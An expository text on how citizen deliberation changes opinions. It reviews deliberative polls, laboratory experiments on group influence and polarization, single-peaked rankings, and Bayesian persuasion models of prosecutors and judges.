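In a typical study of citizen deliberation, researchers ask people to rate or rank policies before and after a discussion, and often give them a short factual quiz. They don't ask Clara and Ruth's question, which is how someone would vote if the chance of jobs were still what she once thought, so the studies measure changes in policy preferences. To judge whether beliefs or basic preferences lay behind a change, one has to look at what people learned, whom they talked to and how long the change lasted.

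### How a deliberative poll works

Much of the evidence comes from deliberative polls, which James Fishkin of Stanford University and his colleagues have organized since 1994. The organizers interview a random sample of the public, then invite them to a weekend of discussion, usually paying those who attend. Those who accept get a briefing on the main arguments for and against each proposal.

At the weekend, the organizers randomly assign participants to small groups. A moderator keeps each group civil and makes sure it considers arguments on both sides, without giving her own opinion. The groups also agree on questions for panels of experts or officials who disagree. Nobody calls for a show of hands or tries to bring the groups to a common decision. At the end, each participant answers the original questions again confidentially. The organizers aim to estimate what the public would think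 if it knew more about an issue and had thought harder about it.

Anything that happens between the two interviews can affect the result, including the briefing, conversations at home and talk over dinner. People also choose whether to attend.

### The New Haven experiment

In *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) isolated the effect of the formal discussions. They interviewed 1,032 people in and around New Haven, Connecticut, and 133 of them came to a deliberative poll in March 2002. Participants discussed what passenger service the local airport should offer and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses.

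The researchers formed sixteen small groups. Eight, chosen at random, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax-sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. On Sunday everyone discussed both issues again. Participants answered the questions before the weekend, after the Saturday morning session and at the end. By the Saturday survey, everyone invited had been sent the same briefing, and the two halves differed only in the issue they had just discussed.

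Participants rated each option from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement). The tax-sharing score is the average rating of two schemes that leave the choice to the towns, minus the rating of full local control. The airport score is the rating of expansion minus the rating of ending passenger service. In the manuscript of their article, Farrar and colleagues report these averages:

| | Before the weekend | After Saturday morning | End of the weekend |
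|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-sharing score, people who discussed it first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Tax-sharing score, people who discussed it second | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Airport score, people who discussed it first | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Airport score, people who discussed it second | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On tax-sharing, the half that discussed it first moved by 0.31, while the other half hardly moved. The other half then moved by 0.32 when it discussed the issue. Both halves had the briefing and the conversations at home, so these can't explain the pattern. The formal session could explain it, but the session included a panel of experts as well as the small groups, so some of the effect may have come from the panel.

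The airport results are less clear. By Saturday midday, support for expansion had fallen by 0.168 among those who had discussed the airport and by 0.085 among those who had not. With only 132 people in the analysis, the difference of 0.083 could easily be due to chance. The standard errors in the manuscript imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.27, so the morning's discussion may have had no effect or one almost as large as on tax-sharing. The other half discussed the airport that afternoon and their score barely changed, which is some evidence that discussion had little or no effect. Farrar and colleagues conclude that most of the change on the airport came before the weekend, through reading and casual conversation.

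They think the issues differed because people had already heard so much about the airport. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned tax-sharing seven times. Residents may have had less left to learn about the airport, or firmer opinions about it.

Knowledge and opinions about tax-sharing changed together. The quiz covered whether state law lets towns share property tax (it does) and whether the towns with the most valuable property have low, average or high tax rates (they have the lowest). By Saturday midday, correct answers had risen from 23.5 to 64 per cent among those who discussed tax-sharing first, but only from 27.3 to 33.6 per cent among the others.

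We would expect this pattern if discussion changes preferences by changing beliefs, but the same session may have produced both changes without one causing the other. The fact about tax rates could also affect preferences in two ways. A resident who already cared about fairness between towns might support tax-sharing once she learned that the richest towns pay the lowest rates. Another might begin to care about fairness between towns after hearing the same fact. Both would answer the quiz question correctly and rate tax-sharing higher.

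Farrar and colleagues mention both possibilities and describe a way to compare them. If people mainly learn how a policy affects the interests they already have, their backgrounds should predict their opinions better after the discussion than before. Hotel owners and people under the flight path, for example, would move to opposite sides. If people instead give more weight to the public interest, their backgrounds should predict their opinions less well. The manuscript does not report this comparison for New Haven. The test would also be imperfect, because a hotel owner who learned that a longer runway would bring him no guests might stop supporting it without giving any more weight to the public interest.

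### America in One Room

A later poll covered issues that divided people along party lines. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas, and all but three stayed to the end. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a control group of 844 people who answered the same questions but had no briefing or organized discussion.

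Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of them the parties began far apart: most members of one party were on one side of the scale and most members of the other party were on the other, with at least 15 per cent of each party at its end of the scale. The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of these 26. Fishkin and colleagues count 20 on which the change was significant compared with the control group, including a trade agreement that both parties came to support.

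| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31, 6.34 | 3.26, 2.57 | 5.05, 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
| Commit to a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.94 | 3.5, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

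The parties didn't move towards each other on any of these issues. Both became more favourable to refugees, with Republicans changing more. Both became less favourable to the minimum wage and the savings bond, with Democrats changing more. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap between the parties grew slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

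People who started at 0 or 10 could only stay put or move inwards, so some would probably have moved in any second survey. But on all 26 proposals, people at the extremes moved closer together significantly more than their counterparts in the control group. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party, by 13 points out of 100 among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, while feelings in the control group hardly changed.

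The comparison measures the combined effect of the briefing, the experts and the discussion, and gives only hints about what changed in people's minds. Democrats who turned against expensive proposals worried about the national debt, and some doubts about the minimum wage concerned applying one figure to places with different costs. A Democrat could accept those points and still care just as much about low-paid workers. On immigration, many participants had relatives or acquaintances without legal status, and the groups heard about them. A Republican who moved from 8 to 5 may have learned how such people live or begun to give their welfare more weight, as with Ruth and the man from the next town.

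In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) went back to both groups. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Compared with the control group, the overall change seems to have disappeared. People may have forgotten what they learned, heard new arguments during the election campaign, or stopped thinking about considerations that had seemed important in Dallas.

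Voting intentions nevertheless differed a year after the weekend. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a civic awakening, in which participants followed the campaign more closely and thought more highly of their own political opinions. But the participants were already better educated than the control group, and their average score was 0.33 points more liberal. When the researchers used the control group to predict how participants would vote, the predictions were close for most people and underestimated support for Biden mainly among those who had started slightly left of centre. Changed opinions about policy account for little of the difference. The researchers estimate that the weekend's leftward shift on policy raised the probability of a Biden vote by only about two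 percentage points, while his share of the vote was 15 points higher among the participants.

### Learning facts and hearing arguments

According to Farrar and colleagues, the participants in earlier deliberative polls who knew most at the end also tended to change their views most. In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) compared knowledge with another explanation for opinion change, that people respond to good arguments from someone talking to them directly.

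He used recordings of an online poll from January 2004, in which 264 people in 15 groups discussed national issues by voice chat for five hours in all. Coders rated how well speakers justified each of 2,332 statements and noted whether the speaker was addressing the whole group or one person. Speakers gave a reasonably developed justification for about 75 per cent of statements to one person, compared with 41 per cent of statements to the group.

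Westwood then counted the justified statements that each participant received from more liberal and more conservative members. On four questions about the Iraq war and trade, each justified statement from a more liberal member was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. On three of the four, each one from a more conservative member was associated with a shift of 0.06 to 0.10 points in the conservative direction. Gains in knowledge didn't predict a change on any of the four.

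This is weaker evidence against learning than it appears, because 24 of the 31 questions in Westwood's overall knowledge quiz asked where the presidential candidates stood. Someone can know that a candidate opposes a trade agreement without knowing how the agreement affects employment. Even a quiz about the issue itself can miss a change of belief, as it might have with Clara, because a well-justified argument can make a forecast more credible to people without teaching them a new fact.

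Some of the opinions Westwood measured were beliefs, such as whether free trade means more jobs overall. Another opinion, whether protecting existing jobs matters more than lower prices and new jobs, is closer to a basic preference. Justified statements from more liberal members predicted movement on both questions. But a person might change her answer to the second question only because she now expected free trade to create fewer jobs.

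It is also unclear whether the arguments caused the changes, because participants were not randomly assigned to hear them. Participants who sound undecided prompt others to try to persuade them, and they may have been about to change their minds anyway.

Random assignment to groups solves part of this problem. If people assigned to left-leaning groups end up to the left of similar people assigned to right-leaning groups, the influence of the group is a good explanation. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather Than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2021) analysed a large field experiment on US fiscal policy that randomly assigned participants to groups. They developed a statistical method to separate group influence from random error in survey answers. They found systematic persuasion, which they contrast with group polarization, the tendency of like-minded groups to become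 more extreme.

They looked for persuasion both on a general left-right scale and on particular policies. Comparing the two does not reliably separate changes of values from changes of belief. Someone who came to believe that public debt will soon push up interest rates, for instance, could change her answers on taxes, pensions and defence all at once. She would appear to have moved to the right even if her aims had not changed.

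### Talking compared with thinking alone

If other people's arguments matter, working through material alone should have less effect than also discussing it with others. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues tested this in 2017 in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*. They had 402 constituents of two US senators consider immigration reform online. Of these, 198 discussed it in small groups by text chat. Another 102 worked alone through the same videos, options and trade-offs, on pages that made it hard to rush. The remaining 102, the control group, had access to the same information but could skip it.

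Across 41 survey questions on topics such as satisfaction, knowledge, emotions and trust in government, discussion raised the average answer by 5.8 points out of 100 compared with the control group, and solitary deliberation raised it by 3.3. On questions about whether people felt their minds had changed, the gains were 9 points for discussion and 5 for solitary deliberation. Scores on the factual quiz rose more with solitary deliberation (7 points) than with discussion (4 points), although that difference could be due to chance.

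So people who talked reported more change but didn't learn more of the facts in the quiz, which fits Westwood's result. This doesn't show that their basic preferences moved, because the questions about changed minds also covered learning, confusion and respect for opponents, and relied on people's own impressions. Participants in the discussions liked the experience more, which may have made them readier to say that it had affected them. Minozzi and colleagues didn't compare support for particular reforms before and after. Those in the discussion groups also had to turn up at a fixed time, which may have selected keener people. The researchers reweighted the three sets to match on age, education, political interest and other characteristics, but this couldn't remove differences they didn't measure.

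### Majority cycles and single-peaked rankings

Discussion might make a vote more meaningful even if people still disagree afterward. Suppose three residents rank the options for New Haven's airport as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | Expand | Maintain | End service |
| Second resident | Maintain | End service | Expand |
| Third resident | End service | Expand | Maintain |

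Two of the three prefer expanding the service to maintaining it, two prefer maintaining it to ending it, and two prefer ending it to expanding it. This is a *majority cycle*, and it lets whoever sets the order of votes influence the outcome. If the first vote is between expanding and maintaining the service, expanding wins and then loses to ending it. If the first vote is between maintaining and ending the service, maintaining wins and then loses to expanding it.

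Rankings are *single-peaked* when the options fit on one line and everyone likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite. The natural line here runs from ending the service, through maintaining it, to expanding it. The first two residents' rankings fit this line, but the third's doesn't, because she puts maintaining the service last, perhaps thinking that a small airport brings noise without many jobs. Reordering the options wouldn't help, because the middle option can't be anyone's last choice if rankings are single-peaked, and here every option is somebody's last choice.

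If the third resident moved "maintain the service" up to second, all three rankings would fit the line, and that option would beat each alternative by two votes to one. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when rankings are single-peaked, there is always at least one option that no other can defeat by a majority.

Discussion could just as well create a cycle. Suppose the third resident began with that revised ranking, and a speaker then convinced her with a good argument that expanding the service would be better than maintaining it. She would end up with the ranking in the table, which produces the cycle.

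Large groups almost never have perfectly single-peaked rankings, so researchers measure how close they come. They look for the largest set of participants whose rankings all fit one line and divide its size by the size of the sample:

*S* = *m*/*n*

where *m* is the number of people who fit and *n* is the total. In the three-resident example, *S* is 2/3.

In New Haven, *S* for tax-sharing rose from 0.52 to 0.80 over the weekend. The randomized order again suggests that the formal session caused the rise. Among those who discussed tax-sharing first, *S* rose from 0.47 to 0.78 by Saturday midday. Among the others, it rose only from 0.56 to 0.63 by then, and reached 0.84 after they had discussed tax-sharing too. On the airport, *S* rose only from 0.77 to 0.81 in the whole sample, and the session seems to have made little difference. The starting values for the two issues aren't strictly comparable,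 because rankings of three options fit a line more easily than rankings of four.

On both issues, one option could already beat all the others before the weekend, so there was no cycle for the increase to remove. Expansion remained the winning option for the airport. The discussion's practical effect was on tax-sharing, where the majority's choice changed from sharing with state incentives to voluntary agreements between towns.

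Farrar and colleagues suggest that rankings might come to fit a line because participants adopt the ordering that politicians use, influence each other's idea of what the issue is about, or work out a sensible ordering for themselves. None of these requires participants to adopt a new aim. *S* would rise whether the third resident moved "maintain" up because she learned that a small airport supports more jobs than she thought or because she now minds the noise less.

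According to Farrar and colleagues, List, Fishkin, Robert Luskin and Iain McLean found that rankings in other polls generally moved closer to single-peakedness after deliberation. The people who knew most at the end accounted for most of the movement, and the increases were smaller on issues that had already received a lot of public attention. Yet agreement on any particular ranking tended to fall. People came to share an ordering of the options but differed more over which was best. This is what one would expect if people learned from discussion what the options involved, then chose according to aims that had differed all along.

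## Whether reasons or group influence move people

Someone who changes her mind at a meeting has heard arguments, but she has also spent an evening with her neighbours and learned what they want. A sceptic about deliberation thinks the neighbours influence her more than the arguments do. On this view, Ruth puts less weight on quiet because she has come to like people who want the airport to grow, and she uses the arguments only to explain the change.

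Psychologists describe several ways a group could have this effect. In *conformity*, people move towards what most others think or do. In *social comparison*, they want to look good to themselves and others, so they move towards whatever seems most admirable, even if few people are doing it. *Social identity* is a feeling of belonging to the group, which leads people to give other members' interests more weight. The rival explanation is *persuasion*, in which people move towards the side with the most convincing arguments.

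These explanations predict different results. If Ruth conformed, her new opinion should depend on what her neighbours thought at the start. If she became attached to them, the change should fade when the issue affects strangers instead of her neighbours. If their arguments persuaded her, she should apply what she learned to strangers too.

### Ten minutes of talk about money

Experiments on dividing money leave people little to learn about the consequences. Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026), in *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, put 240 people in groups of five at a laboratory in Lyon and randomly gave each a position from richest to poorest. Each person privately ranked seven ways of dividing money within the group, including these three (in euros):

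| | Most unequal | Middle option | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich member A | 26.5 | 19 | 11 |
| Rich member B | 16 | 13.5 | 11 |
| Middle member C | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Poor member D | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Poor member E | 1.5 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 60 | 57.5 | 55 |

Equality cost the rich members money and slightly reduced the total, while the middle member got 11 euros in every case. Any member's ranking could determine what the whole group received, so everyone had a reason to rank honestly.

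After the first ranking, 175 participants discussed the options in a written chat for ten minutes. They then ranked the options again in private, first for the same group and later for a new group they had not talked to. The other 65 learned how many members of their group had ranked each option first, then spent ten minutes writing about the reasons for and against the options, without ever talking to each other. They then made the same two private rankings.

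Among participants who chatted, the share who liked the equal division best rose from 46 to 65 per cent after the chat, then fell to 55 per cent with the new group. Ferreira and colleagues also scored each full ranking from 0 (least egalitarian) to 1 (most egalitarian).

| Average score | Before | Afterwards, same group | Afterwards, new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who chatted | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
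| Rich members who chatted | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Middle members who chatted | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Poor members who chatted | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| All who wrote alone | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

To separate the causes, they assume that attachment to the chat partners stops mattering with a new group, while the effects of persuasion and comparison carry over. The drop from the same group to the new one then measures social identity. The solitary writers knew what others had chosen but heard no arguments, so their change measures social comparison. Persuasion is the remainder:

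total shift 0.190 = identity 0.091 + comparison 0.045 + persuasion 0.054

Identity therefore accounts for nearly half of the overall shift and persuasion for a little over a quarter. The estimates for persuasion and comparison could each be due to chance, but their sum is clearly above zero. Identity explains about three quarters of the shift among rich members, who had to pay for equality, but almost none of it among middle members, who did not.

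Simple conformity explains little of the shift, because groups moved towards equality whatever their typical member had initially wanted. The chats offer some evidence for persuasion. Groups made about eleven times as many arguments about fairness and equality as about the total payout, and more of these arguments were associated with a larger shift, up to a point. But people who were already coming to favour equality may have made more arguments for it.

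The split between identity and persuasion depends heavily on the assumption about the new group. A rich member may find it hard to answer when the poorest member asks why a random draw should give one of them 26.50 euros and the other 1.50. If that question loses its force in a new group, where nobody asks it, the method counts the effect of an argument as identity. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also point out that some attachment may carry over to the new group, which the method would count as persuasion. The estimate of persuasion for middle members is very imprecise because only 13 of the solitary writers were in that position.

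New beliefs about the payments can't explain why rich members became generous and then mostly stopped, but their basic preferences may not have changed. A rich member may always have been willing to give up more for people she has talked to than for strangers, and the chat turned four strangers into acquaintances. The middle members' basic preferences are more likely to have changed, because they applied their new ranking to people they had never met. The session lasted about an hour, so how long they kept this ranking is unknown.

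### Generosity towards people outside the group

Attachment to the group is a less obvious explanation when the money goes to someone else. Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, had people decide alone, then in a group after discussion, then alone again. *Deliberation and Polarization*, a preprint, used the same design with 216 participants, who divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organization. Some groups contained only people whose first choices were similar, and others were mixed.

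Discussion made choices less extreme in every condition. The effect was largest for selfish people in mixed groups, but groups of only selfish people also chose less selfishly than their members had alone. These members can't have been conforming to each other's first choices, because those were all selfish. Jachimowicz and Puppe suggest that people were following a norm. Someone who would privately keep most of the money may be reluctant to propose that aloud, even to four people who would do the same. This resembles what Elster calls the civilizing force of hypocrisy, in a setting where real money was at stake.

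The effect did not persist when people went back to deciding alone. The discussion changed what groups did, but there is no sign that it changed what members wanted for themselves. This supports the sceptic more than the Lyon experiment does, because about half of the shift there persisted when the groups changed. However, people in the middle round had to vote on a joint decision as well as talk. Sharing responsibility might itself affect generosity, and that effect would also end when people decided alone.

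### Coming to like the team's choice

Unlike these two experiments, *Deliberation improves collective decisions* (Grillos, 2019) used a problem with a correct answer that participants could find by sharing information. In a laboratory in Nairobi, 570 people practised three computer tasks (counting letters, moving sliders and responding to arrows) and said which they preferred. Teams of five then worked on one task for ten minutes to earn money for a shared fund. Some teams were assigned their task at random, others chose it by majority vote, and the rest had to discuss the options until they all agreed.

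Here "preference" means the task a person would choose. In the teams that discussed, 31 per cent of people switched from another task to the one their team had picked, compared with fewer than 20 per cent in the other teams. Nearly half of the people in the discussing teams had preferred that task from the start, so about six in ten of those who could have switched did.

Conformity could explain why people adopted their team's choice, but it poorly explains how the teams chose. In 15 of the discussing teams, most members initially favoured a task that was not the most profitable for the team. Nine of these teams chose the most profitable task anyway, while only 4 of 18 voting teams in the same position did. If members had followed the majority, discussion would not have brought this advantage. Most of the reasons they gave were about how easy the tasks were, which gave teammates useful information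 about each other's abilities.

It is less clear that the discussion itself made people like the task more. They stated their final preference after working on the task for ten minutes and hearing what they had earned. Teams that held a discussion had usually picked a task they were good at, so their members may have come to like it because the work went well. A preference between ways of earning money can also change with beliefs about which pays best.

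People in the discussing teams completed about five more items each than people whose task came from the random draw. Once Grillos adjusted for how good they had already been at the chosen task, the remaining difference could have been due to chance. People who had switched to the team's task seemed to work a little harder. Grillos estimates that this raised output by 0.42 items per person, with an uncertainty range that extends nearly to zero. More cooperative people may also have been more willing both to switch and to work. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that people's stated preferences changed than that they tried harder.

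### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

The sceptic's most familiar evidence is group polarization, which hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries have found, according to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 Colorado citizens meet in groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met separately from people from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one.

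The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. According to an account on Oxford University Press's blog, the discussions lasted only about 15 minutes, and in nearly all the groups, members' views ended up much closer to each other. Members' anonymous statements also became more extreme after the discussion, so they weren't merely performing for each other. But they made these statements straight after talking, and their views may have moved back once they returned to more varied company.

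People can become more extreme without any group pressure, by reasoning correctly from the evidence they share. Suppose five residents each think there is a 50% chance that the airport jobs will come. Each then reads a different report that was twice as likely to appear if the jobs were coming as if they weren't, which raises each resident's estimate to about 67%. If the reports are independent and the residents share them at a meeting, the odds become 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, and all five should leave about 97% confident that the jobs will come.

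If all five had read the same report, they should have stayed at 2/3. They would still reach 0.97 if each took the other four opinions as new evidence. Glaeser and Sunstein call people who make this kind of mistake "Credulous Bayesians" in *Extremism and Social Learning*. They accept that polarization can be rational, but think that in many settings people give too much weight to what others tell them. In both versions, discussion changes people's beliefs but not their goals. This explanation fits global warming better than civil unions, where disagreement depends more on values. The liberals in Boulder may also have wanted to seem like good liberals to each other.

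Mixed groups hear a wider range of arguments. Deliberative polls also provide a balanced briefing and a moderator, and they do not require a joint decision. Sunstein notes that groups in these polls do not systematically polarize, which he attributes to the setting and its balanced materials. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, covers 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 deliberative polls. In these polls, groups did not routinely or strongly polarize, become more uniform or adopt the views of their more privileged members.

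The Colorado groups differed from these groups in several ways, so the comparison can't show which safeguard matters most. Like-mindedness alone doesn't always polarize a group. In Jachimowicz and Puppe's experiment, groups made up only of selfish people moved towards the middle, perhaps because nearly everyone recognizes a norm of generosity. The liberals and conservatives in Colorado had no shared norm to move them in the same direction.

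### The effect of the opening instructions

If group influence depends on the setting, a small change in the rules of discussion might increase or reduce it. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) had 122 students in Geneva discuss whether foreigners who had lived there legally for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. The students got no briefing and heard no experts. They talked for about 75 minutes in twelve groups, and each group got one of three opening instructions. Some groups had to state and justify their positions immediately. Others had to introduce themselves without taking a position. The rest discussed relevant values and facts first, and took positions after about 40 minutes.

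| Opening instruction | Average size of opinion change (0–10 scale) | Average change in support for foreigners' rights | Significant gain in knowledge | Influence of the group's starting view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a position | 1.0 | 0.0 | Yes | 0.17 |
| Take no position | 1.8 | −1.4 | No | 1.14 |
| Reflect first | 1.2 | +0.1 | Yes | 0.49 |

The last column gives the difference in a student's opinion change for each extra point of initial support from the typical other group member. Where students began without taking positions, the estimates imply that a student would become about 2 points less favourable if the others in the group started at 6, and about 1.4 points more favourable if the others started at 9.

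Opinions changed most in groups where students learned no facts and were most influenced by the group. These groups also made more empty remarks and mentioned fewer relevant facts. Only about 1 per cent of their contributions argued explicitly against extending foreigners' rights, so explicit arguments are a poor explanation for the 1.4-point fall in their support for those rights.

The results are uncertain because only four groups of about ten people received each instruction. The standard errors that Baccaro and colleagues report suggest that the difference in group influence between the instructions to take no position and to reflect first could be due to chance. The steadier opinions were also not necessarily more reasoned. Students who had declared a position in front of the others may have kept it to avoid losing face, which is also a social pressure. All the students answered the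 final questions the same evening, so it is unknown whether the larger changes faded sooner.

### Moderators who take sides

Moderators are supposed to protect a discussion from this kind of influence, but they may also exert it. Spada and Vreeland (2010), in *Participatory Decision Making*, tested this in a politics course whose 107 students voted on their own writing and exam requirements. Before each vote, the students discussed the two options for 15 minutes in groups of about five. The moderators were graduate students with no power over grades. Some were randomly assigned to read three neutral statements, and others to read three statements in favour of one option and nod or shake their heads as people spoke. The students, who didn't know about the experiment, then voted by secret ballot.

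| Moderator | Students who changed their preference |
|---|---|
| Supported the option the student already preferred | 0 of 58 |
| Stayed neutral | 15 of 90 (17%) |
| Supported another option | 25 of 66 (38%) |

These students cared about the choice and had a good idea of what each option would involve, so they had little to learn. They also voted by secret ballot, so it is unlikely that they were only trying to please the moderator. But the reasons in the moderators' statements could have persuaded some of them. To separate the effect of those reasons from the effect of the moderator's role, researchers would need to have an ordinary participant read the same statements in other groups.

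The votes set the real course requirements, so unlike someone giving a polite answer to a survey, a student who followed the moderator might have had to sit an exam she would rather have avoided. However, the students voted as soon as the discussion ended, and Spada and Vreeland did not report whether the students still preferred the same option later.

### Moving together or changing places

If people only drift towards the average view, they should move closer together but stay in the same order, from most to least in favour. If they respond to different arguments in different ways, some should overtake others. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) separates these patterns, which can look the same in overall averages.

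| | Before | If everyone moves halfway to the average | If people change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Jon | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Kim | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Leo | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Both outcomes have the same average and the same spread. To tell them apart, Goyal and colleagues use a statistic called Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of people:

tau = share of pairs that keep their order − share of pairs that reverse it

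When everyone moves halfway to the average, all six pairs keep their order and tau is 1. Tau is 0 when people change places, because three of the six pairs reverse their order.

They applied this to two large online deliberative polls run with Meta, one on rules for virtual worlds and the other on generative AI. In the first, 6,342 people from 32 countries deliberated and 6,101 others only answered the survey twice. The typical tau was 0.248 among those who deliberated and 0.296 among those who didn't, and it was lower with deliberation on 69 of 71 questions. In the second poll, the typical tau was 0.327 with deliberation and 0.385 without.

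The difference is consistent but small. A tau of 0.248 means about 38 per cent of pairs reversed their order, and a tau of 0.296 means about 35 per cent did. Most of the reshuffling therefore also happens without deliberation, presumably because many people give slightly different answers each time someone asks. The comparison group didn't get the briefing either, so reading it may account for some of the extra reversals.

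Goyal and colleagues suggest that reshuffling is a sign of genuine reconsideration, but conformity in small groups could produce it too. Suppose someone who starts at 6 joins a group that averages 3, and someone who starts at 4 joins a group that averages 7. If each moves halfway to the group's average, they end at 4.5 and 5.5, so their order reverses even though neither has weighed an argument. Calculating tau separately within each small group would help rule out conformity.

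Goyal and colleagues examined this more directly using transcripts from a third event, where 617 people from American colleges and universities discussed political and economic reforms in 116 groups. They had a language model rate 6,232 of the participants' statements. Groups that expressed more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and the link was stronger when speakers backed up their points. It also held for people who said nothing about the proposal, so they can't have talked themselves into it. Whether a statement introduced new ideas made no detectable difference.

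However, supportive groups may have been leaning that way before anyone spoke. The researchers controlled for each group's average opinion at the start, but not for what people thought after reading the briefing. Their measure of justification also counted examples and anecdotes, so a moving story could score as highly as a careful argument. Participants completed the final survey at the end of the event, so it is unknown whether their opinions lasted.

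## What adversarial debate does to listeners and debaters

An advocate in an adversarial debate may try to change the listener's beliefs, her basic preferences or both. Most formal theory of persuasion holds her basic preferences fixed, so in that theory he can succeed only by changing her beliefs. In a review of the field, Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, rather than by using payments or threats.

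### How a prosecutor persuades a rational judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a speaker can gain by informing a listener who reasons perfectly and knows the speaker wants to influence her. In their main example, a prosecutor and a judge both start with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full results truthfully.

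If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. He does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also incriminates three innocent defendants in seven. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Incriminating result | Clearing result |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
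| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's probability of guilt | 0.5 | 0 |
| Verdict | Convict | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent. She makes no error of reasoning. Bayes's rule requires only that her probabilities after the investigation average out to the one she started with, and they do:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

The prosecutor benefits because the judge's verdict depends only on whether her belief that the defendant is guilty reaches 0.5. She would have acquitted at 0.3 anyway, so he loses nothing when a result that clears the defendant lowers her belief to zero. In return, he can raise it to exactly 0.5 in as many cases as possible. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the two verdicts seem equally good to her, but without that assumption he could still get almost as many convictions by incriminating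 slightly fewer innocent people.

The investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right in 70. A listener can respond correctly to every piece of evidence and still gain nothing from it if someone with different aims decides what evidence to collect.

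Her basic preferences limit how often he can get a conviction. As long as her threshold is above her starting probability, the highest possible conviction rate is the starting probability divided by the threshold. If she thought a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she would require a 0.9 probability of guilt, and he could get convictions in at most 0.3/0.9, or one third, of cases.

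The same calculation applies to the airport. If the resident puts a weight of 5 on quiet, she needs a 0.5 chance of jobs before she will support the expansion, and she starts at 0.4. A study designed like the prosecutor's investigation would win her vote with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. With a weight of 8, that probability would fall to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the director could lower her weight below 4, she would support the expansion without a study. The model doesn't let him change her weight, though a real advocate might try.

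### What an opponent adds

Suppose the defence can also order tests. Half of the 60 defendants with incriminating results are guilty, so the judge's probability of guilt for each is exactly at her threshold for convicting. If a further test identified one of the guilty, 29 of the other 59 would be guilty. The probability of guilt for those 59 would be about 0.49, so she would acquit them all. She would then be right in 71 cases out of 100, hardly more than before.

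The prosecutor would now want another test of those 59. The losing side can gain by ordering more evidence until the judge knows whether a defendant is guilty, after which neither side can gain. An opponent can therefore bring out the whole truth, but only if both sides can keep investigating. If the investigation ends after one test by the defence, the judge has mostly replaced wrongful convictions with wrongful acquittals.

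In many disputes the evidence already exists, and each side decides what to show. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied speakers who can give a decision-maker verifiable information. In cheap talk models, by contrast, nobody can check a message. They asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, as many people assume it does.

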